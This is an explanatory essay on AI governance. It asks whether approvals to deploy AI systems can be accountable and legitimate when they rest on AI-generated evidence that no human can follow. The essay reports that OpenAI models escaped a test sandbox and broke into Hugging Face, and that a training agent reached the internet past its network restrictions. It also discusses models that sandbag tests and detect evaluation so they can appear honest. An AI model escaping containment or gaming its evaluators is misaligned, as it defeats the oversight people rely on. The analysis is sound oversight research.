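# Accountability and Legitimacy When AI Systems Are Approved on Evidence No Accountable Human Understands

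## What does it mean to approve an AI system on evidence nobody accountable understands?

Before a company releases a powerful AI system, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. The decision rests on evidence such as test results, expert reports and estimates of how likely the system is to cause serious harm. AI systems now produce or judge part of that evidence, and as they grow more capable, they may produce analyses that no human can follow. A company director, a government official or a judge could then have to approve a system, or uphold its approval, for reasons that neither they nor their advisers can check. It is unclear whether such an approval could be valid, and who should answer for it if the system caused harm.

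### Deployment decisions and safety cases

A deployment decision settles whether people may use an AI system and on what terms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.) A developer may let only its own staff use a model, sell access to it over the internet, or publish it for anyone to download. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. Approval is often conditional. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded that the company's model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that the model needed stronger safeguards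 for release.

A developer can set out the grounds for such a decision in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated kind of deployment. Buhl and colleagues give it four components, which they illustrate with a sketch. The objective in the sketch is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million. The argument is that the system could not cause such an event even if it attempted to, and this rests on smaller claims, each about one dangerous capability that the system lacks. The evidence includes test results, reports from outsiders who tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and a forecast of what later improvements might add. The scope states who gets access and how far the system may improve before the developer must write a new case. Reviewers presume that the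 system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so besides presenting good test results, the developer must show why those tests bear on the objective.

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The offshore oil and rail industries adopted them later, also after disasters. After six decades of use, there is still little robust evidence that the method works. Habli and colleagues say that industries adopt it on "face validity", and that it can become a paperwork exercise. The method is newer among AI developers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

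Several people may have to act on the document. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. Where the law requires permission, a regulator also reads the document. A court becomes involved later, if someone challenges the regulator's approval or sues over harm. The *accountable decision-maker* is the person or body that makes the deployment decision and can be called to answer for it, usually the board or the regulator.

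### An invented approval

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, which an *AI assessor* has examined. An AI assessor is an AI system that produces or judges the evidence used to approve another AI system. This assessor has already cleared 300 other systems, and none caused a serious incident in its first year. It used an analysis that no human can follow to estimate that the new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one in its first year. Such an incident would cost $200 billion, and the developer has $20 billion.

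If the assessor's figure is right, the expected loss is $200 million, which the developer could pay a hundred times over. But if the loss occurred, it would be $200 billion, ten times the developer's total assets, and other people would bear at least $180 billion of it.

The board and the regulator can understand some of the evidence. Anyone can read a list of 300 systems and check whether they caused incidents. But the analysis behind the 1 in 1,000 figure is *opaque evidence*, meaning that no accountable human can follow how it supports the safety claim, even with time and access.

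Definitions of a safety case disagree on whether it may contain evidence that no accountable person understands. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a long-standing definition that asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". By that wording, a developer whose argument depends on an assessor's analysis that nobody accountable understands has not produced a safety case. Neither the definition that Buhl and colleagues use nor the version of UK Defence Standard 00-56 that Habli and colleagues quote includes the word "comprehensible".

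### Understanding and knowing

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that nobody can justify deploying a frontier system, or refusing to deploy it, without sufficient understanding. Someone who wanted to rely on the AI assessor would deny this premise, so the disagreement depends largely on what understanding is.

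Barrett and colleagues take their definition of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Elgin holds that understanding a topic means committing oneself to a "comprehensive, systematically linked body of information that is grounded in fact". This commitment must be responsive to reasons and evidence, and it must let the person draw nontrivial inferences, argue, and perhaps act. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) applies Elgin's work to safety cases and stresses grasp, which means being able to use an account, not just recite it. For example, an engineer who understands a bridge can say what would happen if one cable snapped.

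Understanding a subject takes more than knowing facts about it. In *Education and the Advancement of Understanding*, Elgin (1999) called a list of facts that every fourth grader should know "slightly silly", because methods and standards matter as much as facts, and understanding depends on how all three fit together. In *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023), Elgin argues that understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs, because science explains its subjects with models and idealisations. For example, a student who pictures gas molecules as points without size understands gases better because of that picture, even though it is false.

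Knowing that a claim is true is different from understanding why it is true, and it is easier to acquire from someone else. A driver can know that a bridge is safe because an engineer told her, even if she can't explain why it is safe. Optimists and pessimists, as Hazlett calls them in *Understanding and Testimony*, disagree about whether she could gain understanding in the same way.

The board in the invented case is in the driver's position. If the assessor is reliable and its figure is right, the directors may well know that the risk is 1 in 1,000. They would know it by *deference*, accepting a conclusion because of who or what reached it, without following the reasons. They could not explain why the risk is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10, or say which change to the model would raise it. Barrett and colleagues allow a decision-maker to defer on parts of a safety case, so long as she marks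 those parts and gives grounds for her trust.

### How understanding goes missing

Sometimes a safety case is simply too long or too specialised for any one person to understand in full, though some human understands each part. Barrett and colleagues expect this wherever the stakes are high, with understanding spread across many people and documents. A board can deal with it by asking the biologist, the security engineer and the statistician each to explain their part. The argument is weakest where one specialist's conclusion becomes another's assumption, because nobody may have checked that the two fit. With enough time and the right specialists, though, somebody can usually follow the argument from start to finish.

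A hidden or very fast process is harder to deal with. An AI assessor might run a million experiments overnight, or reach its estimate through internal computation that leaves no readable trace. People could then understand every word of the result and still be unable to tell how the assessor produced it. Better records sometimes solve this problem, but not if a team would need centuries to read them.

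The assessor might also reason with concepts that people don't have. For example, it might sort AI systems by a property that predicts accidents very well but matches no human concept. Even the best experts could then study a complete record of its reasoning, with as much time as they wanted, and still not understand it. People may eventually develop the missing concept, as they did with entropy in the nineteenth century, but a board that must vote this month cannot wait for that.

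Evidence that a developer withholds is different from evidence that nobody understands. When a developer keeps its test results as a trade secret, some human understands them or could, so an order to disclose them solves the problem. Disclosure wouldn't help if understanding the evidence required a concept that nobody has. Regulators have a practical reason to distinguish the two, because a company that doesn't want to share its evidence could claim that nobody can understand it.

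People can also fail to notice that they do not understand. Barrett and colleagues point out that a good safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system, but it is weaker evidence once an AI system can draft the document. Bloomfield adds a known bias, the "illusion of explanatory depth," in which people believe they understand something complicated until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A director who has read a fluent summary of the assessor's analysis may sincerely report that she understood the analysis when she did not.

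### Accountability and responsibility

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines *accountability* as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum that can question, judge and impose consequences. The actor may be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a superior, a parliament, an audit office or a court. The obligation to come forward can be informal. The consequences can be a fine, a resignation or simply bad publicity, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Transparency alone does not count as accountability on this definition, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Posting a whole safety case online therefore does not by itself make a developer accountable.

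"Accountability" is also used as a term of praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, the relation just described. A conscientious board that nobody can question is accountable only in the first sense.

The same body can hold others to account and be held to account itself. A board oversees the company's officers and answers to the regulator, whose decisions a court may review. Much of this still works when the evidence is opaque. The regulator can summon the directors, ask why they trusted the assessor, and punish them if the answer is poor. The directors can reply that the assessor had cleared 300 systems without a serious incident, which justifies their reliance on it up to a point. But if the regulator then asks why this particular model is safe, neither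 the directors nor anyone else present can answer.

Responsibility is a broader idea than accountability, since people can be responsible for things that no forum asks about. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of responsibility, derived from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

| Sense | Meaning | If the new model caused an incident |
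|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor was a cause of the event, though not necessarily the only or the main one | The assessor's estimate and the board's vote both contributed |
| Role | Tasks, moral duties or legal duties come with the actor's position | The assessor had the task of estimating the risk; the directors had a duty to take care |
| Moral | The actor is an author of the event, or is open to blame for it | The directors might deserve blame if they had ignored a warning |
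| Legal | The actor is liable to a legal sanction for the event | A court might order the developer to pay damages |

The distinction between these senses is sharpest for the AI assessor. It can be a cause and have a task, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have moral or legal duties or be liable for anything. A company, by contrast, is a legal person and can be responsible in all four senses. No legal system treats an AI system as a person, and in their view an AI system cannot choose to act differently. Other philosophers reach the same moral conclusion on the grounds that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. An incident might therefore have many causes but nobody who meets the usual conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Ryan, Porter, Fearnley and colleagues (2025), in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*,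 propose that safety engineers chart who is responsible, and in which sense, as part of the safety justification, before anything goes wrong.

### Legitimacy and being right

A decision has *legitimacy* when those affected have reason to accept it as validly made, even if they disagree with it. This is normative legitimacy, which is what "legitimacy" alone means here. Legal legitimacy is narrower and requires only that the right body made the decision, within its powers and by the procedure the law sets. A decision has perceived legitimacy when people do accept it. A regulator could complete every step the statute requires and enjoy wide public trust while copying the developer's conclusions unread. Its approvals might then be lawful and popular, but the people who would bear the losses would still have no good reason to accept them.

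A decision can be correct without being legitimate. If an official approves a safe enough model in return for a bribe, the decision is correct but the approval carries no authority. A legitimate decision can also be mistaken. A regulator may examine every test, hear every objector and give honest reasons, and still approve a model with a flaw that no available method could have found. The people affected nevertheless had reason to accept that approval when the regulator made it.

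A first year without an incident is very weak evidence that the assessor was right about the new model's risk, and no evidence that the board was entitled to believe the assessor. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, as the assessor estimated, about 999 of every 1,000 models like it will have no incident in their first year. If the risk is ten times higher, about 990 will have none.

The directors in the invented case have to decide whether to release the model on the assessor's word, knowing that their company could pay for at most a tenth of the damage. The regulator has to decide whether the public, which would bear most of the rest, has reason to accept a permit whose grounds the regulator cannot state. If someone sues to strike down the permit before any harm occurs, a court would have to decide whether an agency may rely on an analysis it cannot explain. If the case arrives after the harm, the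 court would have to allocate $200 billion of losses, with every defendant citing the same 300 systems.

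## How far do deployment decisions already rest on such evidence?

In late 2026, the companies that build frontier models decide whether to release them. No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires them to get a regulator's permission first. The regulator in the invented case, who can refuse a permit, therefore has no real counterpart yet. The accountable decision-maker is usually the company's leadership or board.

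### Who decides

OpenAI, whose leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, also requires a safety review before a model moves to a new stage. Reviewers must assess both the model and its safeguards, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, oversees these decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, as the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) reported.

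Anthropic spreads the decision more widely. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blogger's reading of the company's safety policy, lists the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors) as veto points on big advances in capability. The post adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. Five versions of the policy took effect between February and July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

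These companies can also decide not to release models, as Anthropic did without an order from any regulator. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### What the decision-makers read

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties, OpenAI promises to justify in writing why it accepts a model's risks. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it may stop being valid. The framework covers risks of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident. The invented incident would cost $200 billion.

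Most of the evidence consists of tests. Staff set a score in advance that would suggest a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, then check whether the model meets that score. They treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. They also consult experts and ask people to attack the safeguards. The final decision is a "holistic judgment", so no formula connects the evidence to the conclusion, even when every item of evidence is readable.

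Pre-deployment tests can also miss failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When staff began using it, they saw new kinds of failure that the tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is closer to a full safety case. It runs to 186 pages, by the count in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covers three threats: misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developer did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment is divided into numbered claims, one of which is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, lessons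 from adversarially designed training, an account of how it trained the new models, and the results of its alignment tests.

The account of training partly answers a criticism that Feakins and colleagues make of frontier safety cases in general. They object that developers argue mainly from tests at release. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, argue from the design decisions they made to prevent accidents, and a test flight is only one part of their case. This difference matters more when people cannot follow a model's reasoning, because good test results are then weak evidence of how the model will behave in untested situations.

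### Who checks from outside

Outside reviewers can follow at least some of this evidence well enough to reject it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed that argument, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support it. A board that received both documents could have understood the argument and METR's objection.

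Developers are now giving outside reviewers more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants legislation to include them.

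Much of this review is voluntary. Under its framework, OpenAI "may solicit" outside experts. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Trust request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, so at least management does not choose them alone.

### What the law requires

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to AI developers' own safety frameworks. The laws mostly require developers to write such frameworks, publish information about their models and report serious incidents.

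Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. They do not have to tell the public. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report this because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

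New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

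The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market or remove them from it, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, 2026). But it does not approve models before release.

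These laws make it easier to identify who is accountable. OpenAI's framework names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for the European code of practice, with the Irish company's directors overseeing the risks. But none of the four laws includes a test of whether the directors understand the evidence. Barrett and colleagues have proposed a way to assess this, but no legislature has adopted it. A developer could publish its framework on time, report every incident and still release a model based on an estimate that nobody at the company could explain.

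### Evidence that AI produces

OpenAI and Anthropic do not report what share of their safety evidence comes from AI systems, but AI already does much of the work of producing it. In August 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software (Benzinga, 2026).

AI also searches for weaknesses. Anthropic used to rely heavily on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. The company built an automated system and compared its findings with those from bounties that ran from April to September on the company's biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete in October, almost three months early.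 If the system finds a prompt that gets past a safeguard, a person can easily check the finding by entering the same prompt. A report that the system found nothing is much harder to check, because the system may have looked in the wrong places.

Monitoring has the same weakness. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network settings, although the company had meant to keep it off the open internet. An automated monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company stopped the job about two and a half hours afterwards, according to 日本時事新聞. A person could understand that alert, but training involves so many actions that nobody looks at each one, so the company depends on the monitor to select what people see.

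AI has also begun to evaluate safety arguments. Anthropic's August report includes a section of about two pages, "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which the company's AI comments on the argument that the company's models are safe. Anyone can read the review and disagree with it, so it is not opaque evidence. It is less clearly independent, since Claude may share the flaws of the models it reviews.

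The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify this oversight (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It treats verifying the oversight as an open research problem.

### How well AI does safety research, and how well it judges it

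In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers. The agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

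Since each failure came with a measurement, people could compare a model's scores before and after a change without knowing how an agent came up with it. That is a good reason to accept the result if the measurement captures the failure. It might not, for example, if an agent teaches a model to avoid flattery only in the kinds of conversation the test includes. The study also covers small models with failures that researchers already knew how to describe, whereas a release decision often depends on failures nobody has described yet.

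*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can judge research by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and comparing the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing.

A score of 60% means choosing correctly in about 55 of the 92 pairs. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about one time in 25, and a lucky score is more likely when it is the best of several models' scores. The result is only weak evidence that any of these models could judge the proposals. The human estimate is well short of 100%, which suggests that experts often disagree about which proposal is better.

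Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, differences of a few points mean little, but the rerun provides no evidence that this kind of judgement comes automatically as models get better at other things.

The assessor in the invented case has to give a numerical estimate of a new model's risk, and nobody can quickly check whether the estimate is right. In that respect, its work is more like judging research proposals than like reducing a failure that a test can score. Estimating risk and judging proposals are still different tasks, and an AI system might be good at only one of them. But a developer that wanted its board to rely on such an assessor today would have to show that the assessor could do the job, and *TASTE* does not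 help the developer show that.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

With access to internal data, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

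The public cannot check the assessment's main conclusion. METR's staff could, because they had read the evidence and understood it well enough to base an estimate on it. The evidence is therefore withheld rather than opaque, and Anthropic could let a regulator or a court check it in confidence.

The terms of the review reduce the harm from the redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published under these terms, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Redactions need not be this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report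 (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, none of the companies had withheld anything important to its conclusions.

### Which gaps in understanding exist today

Safety arguments too large or specialised for one person to understand are already normal. A director at Anthropic would need to follow 186 pages on misaligned AI, automated research and weapons. Even METR's review of the August report covered only one of these subjects.

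There is partial evidence of processes that are too hidden or too fast for people to follow. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that people are finding it harder to oversee frontier models. During training, OpenAI's models already take more actions than anyone could read. So far, though, developers have mostly ensured that people can read the results and investigate alarms, even when those people cannot follow everything that produced them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a release decision that depended on a single risk estimate whose derivation no one could see.

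Deployment decisions do not yet rest on evidence that depends on concepts people lack. In their published safety documents, OpenAI and Anthropic argue in ordinary terms about questions such as whether a model can help make a weapon or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Experts understand these terms well enough to dispute the arguments.

There are practical reasons to expect developers to rely more on AI assessors anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Benzinga reported that by August Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models score too well for the tests to register further improvement. Boards can easily understand a test score, but they cannot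 use one from a saturated test to judge whether the next model is more dangerous than the last.

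## When is it reasonable to rely on evidence one cannot follow?

People rely every day on evidence they cannot follow. A patient takes a medicine because her doctor prescribed it, and the doctor relied on trials he did not run and may not have read. If the patient is being reasonable, a board that accepts an AI assessor's risk estimate might be too, depending on what justifies her trust and whether the board has similar grounds.

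### Knowledge at second hand

Much of what people know rests on testimony that nobody could check alone, as the philosopher Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, but he had never examined the evidence. He might have been able to examine the evidence for one such belief, but not for all of them. He doubted that he had the mathematical ability to examine the evidence for relativity.

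Hardwig considers an expert who has evidence for a claim and a layperson who has none. The layperson may still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig holds that this makes her belief in the claim rational, even if she could not understand the expert's evidence. If it did not, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known. He adds that a layperson who insists on judging everything for herself will end up with worse beliefs, so it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

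Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number. Hardwig thinks this means either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or that only the group knows it.

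In the physics experiment, though, people understood the separate steps. Hardwig says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, but the board's chain ends with an AI assessor. No group of people knows why the new model's risk is 1 in 1,000. The board could still know the risk at second hand if an AI system can be the expert at the end of the chain. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks some AI systems could fill that role, because an authority needs to be reliable and better placed to know than the user, but may not need to have beliefs.

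Scientists relied on processes they could not follow long before today's AI. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such processes "epistemically opaque". As Schliesser (2026) paraphrases the idea in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, a process is opaque to a decision-maker who cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. Physicists have used some simulations that are opaque in this sense. Opaque evidence about a model's safety is a narrower and harder case, because more time would not help.

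### Goldman's five grounds

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thinks a layperson's trust in experts need not be blind, contrary to the view he attributes to Hardwig. He asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records. A board could use the same kinds of evidence to decide how far to trust an AI assessor.

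A novice can rarely check an expert's premises, but she can watch two experts debate. Goldman argues that if one answers every objection and the other does not, this is some evidence of who knows more. He warns that a quick, smooth delivery is a poor guide to expertise, and Scott Brewer raises the same worry about juries. Delivery is an especially poor guide when the assessor is an AI, which could answer any director's question fluently. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on human feedback made models' wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them.

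A second assessor that agreed with the first would seem to strengthen the case, but Goldman shows that agreement can be worthless. A guru's followers all believe what the guru believes, so counting them adds nothing. Suppose assessors X and Y both clear a model. To measure the strength of X's clearance, divide the chance that X clears a safe model by the chance that it clears an unsafe one. Y's agreement multiplies this by a second ratio:

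P(Y clears, given that X clears and the model is safe) ÷ P(Y clears, given that X clears and the model is unsafe)

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose X clears 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Its clearance multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 4.75. An equally good and fully independent Y would raise the multiplier to about 23. But if Y agrees with 98% of X's correct clearances and 90% of its mistaken ones, the multiplier is only 5.2. Assessors that learned from similar data could easily agree this often, so a board should ask how the second would catch a mistake the first made.

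Credentials are useful because the people who award them have mastered the subject. If an assessor is ahead of every human in its field, nobody can examine it in that way, although examiners could still give it problems with known answers. Goldman also thinks a novice may reasonably trust people trained by proven experts. That reasoning may not extend to new versions of a proven assessor, because in Wang's rerun of *TASTE*, newer models were no better at judging research proposals.

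An expert's interests are often easier to discover than her competence. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The board should therefore ask who built the assessor and who pays for it. The assessor might also be misaligned, and questions about money would not reveal that. Konrad and colleagues cite evidence that language models can selectively underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities when prompted or trained to. They also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, could distinguish tests from real use almost as well as humans could. An assessor with both abilities could appear honest whenever it was being tested.

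Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or lying. He thinks an expert's bias or dishonesty matters more for laypeople than for her peers, who can test her arguments themselves. But an assessor whose analysis no human can follow has no human peers, so everyone is in the layperson's position.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. An ordinary person in 2001 could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, people can conclude that she knows something they do not, because guesses would almost always be wrong. The AI assessor's record of judging 300 systems safe is less impressive, because perhaps nearly all such systems are safe. Similarly, someone who predicted "no eclipse tomorrow" in Santa Fe on 300 consecutive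 days would probably be right every time.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the board trusts the assessor, but the company's security chief has doubts about the new model. Philosophers disagree about what the board should do with those doubts. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's view should replace your own reasons. Lange calls this view "AI preemptionism" when the authority is an AI. The main argument for the view is based on track records. If an authority is right more often than you are, mixing your own reasons with its verdict risks making you less accurate.

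That argument works better for choosing an answer than for deciding how confident to be. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the assessor is right 90% of the time and the security chief 60%, that they make mistakes independently, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. When they disagree, the board should side with the assessor, but with about 86% confidence, compared with 93% when they agree. Disagreement therefore doubles the chance of error, from 7% to 14%, and with $200 billion at stake that could be a good reason to delay the release.

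Lange rejects replacement for other reasons, which he thinks apply more strongly to AI than to human experts. An authority can overlook something that the user knows, and people may assume that a very successful AI system has already considered it. People can also get stuck in a community that trusts the wrong authority, and an AI system gives fewer signs of error, such as hesitation. If a doctor drops her own reasoning in favour of a diagnosis that comes without reasons, she is left with none.

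He proposes that people weigh an AI system's output together with their own evidence. They should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

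In practice this is close to replacement with four exceptions, since a user who finds none of them defers. The last exception is hard to apply to opaque evidence, because the board cannot see what the assessor considered. Lange suggests giving the AI system the missing reasons and asking for an updated assessment. The security chief could do this, but if the assessor returned the same figure, she would not know whether it had taken her reasons into account. Lange accepts that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities. His account concerns what an individual should believe, and democratic decisions may put further limits on deference.

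### Proofs that a computer checks

The board could avoid most of these problems if it could check the assessor's conclusion without trusting the assessor. Mathematicians can sometimes do this.

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer, and acknowledged that nobody could check the proof without one. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that this changed what a proof was. He argued that a mathematician can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end, but that belief in the four-colour theorem depends partly on the experiment of running a computer and trusting that it worked. He imagined Martian mathematicians who accept theorems because a genius called Simon vouches for them, and asked how trusting a computer was different.

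Critics replied that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations, so traditional proofs had an experimental element too. Others distinguished finding a proof from checking it, because the check can be simple even if the search took enormous computing power. A formal proof makes such a check possible. It sets out every step in terms of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, usually for software to check, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The four-colour theorem now has a formal proof.

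On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, in a language called Lean, and nobody could have read it in a day. But the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reported that his own check found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

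Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they understood why. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of AI, had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

They could be so confident because Lean accepts a proof only after a small program, called the kernel, has checked it. If the kernel is sound, nobody needs to trust the 17 million lines or the AI system that wrote them, because even a system that was wrong about everything else or tried to deceive people could not get a false theorem past the kernel.

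Kernels can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief spike in bug discoveries during 2026, as AI became very good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, so that a mistake in one would probably not appear in the others. Breitner wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is consistent. Schliesser doubts that machines checking machines can remove the need for human experts, because the checking machines will also be opaque and need diagnosis and repair. A small kernel reduces this problem, since experts can inspect it far more easily than the proofs it checks.

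Most people who believe the result have not run any of these programs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls believing a Lean-verified claim "basically an appeal to authority". That is true, but these believers are relying on a few checkers and the many people who ran them, whereas a director who trusts an AI assessor's estimate is relying on the system that produced it.

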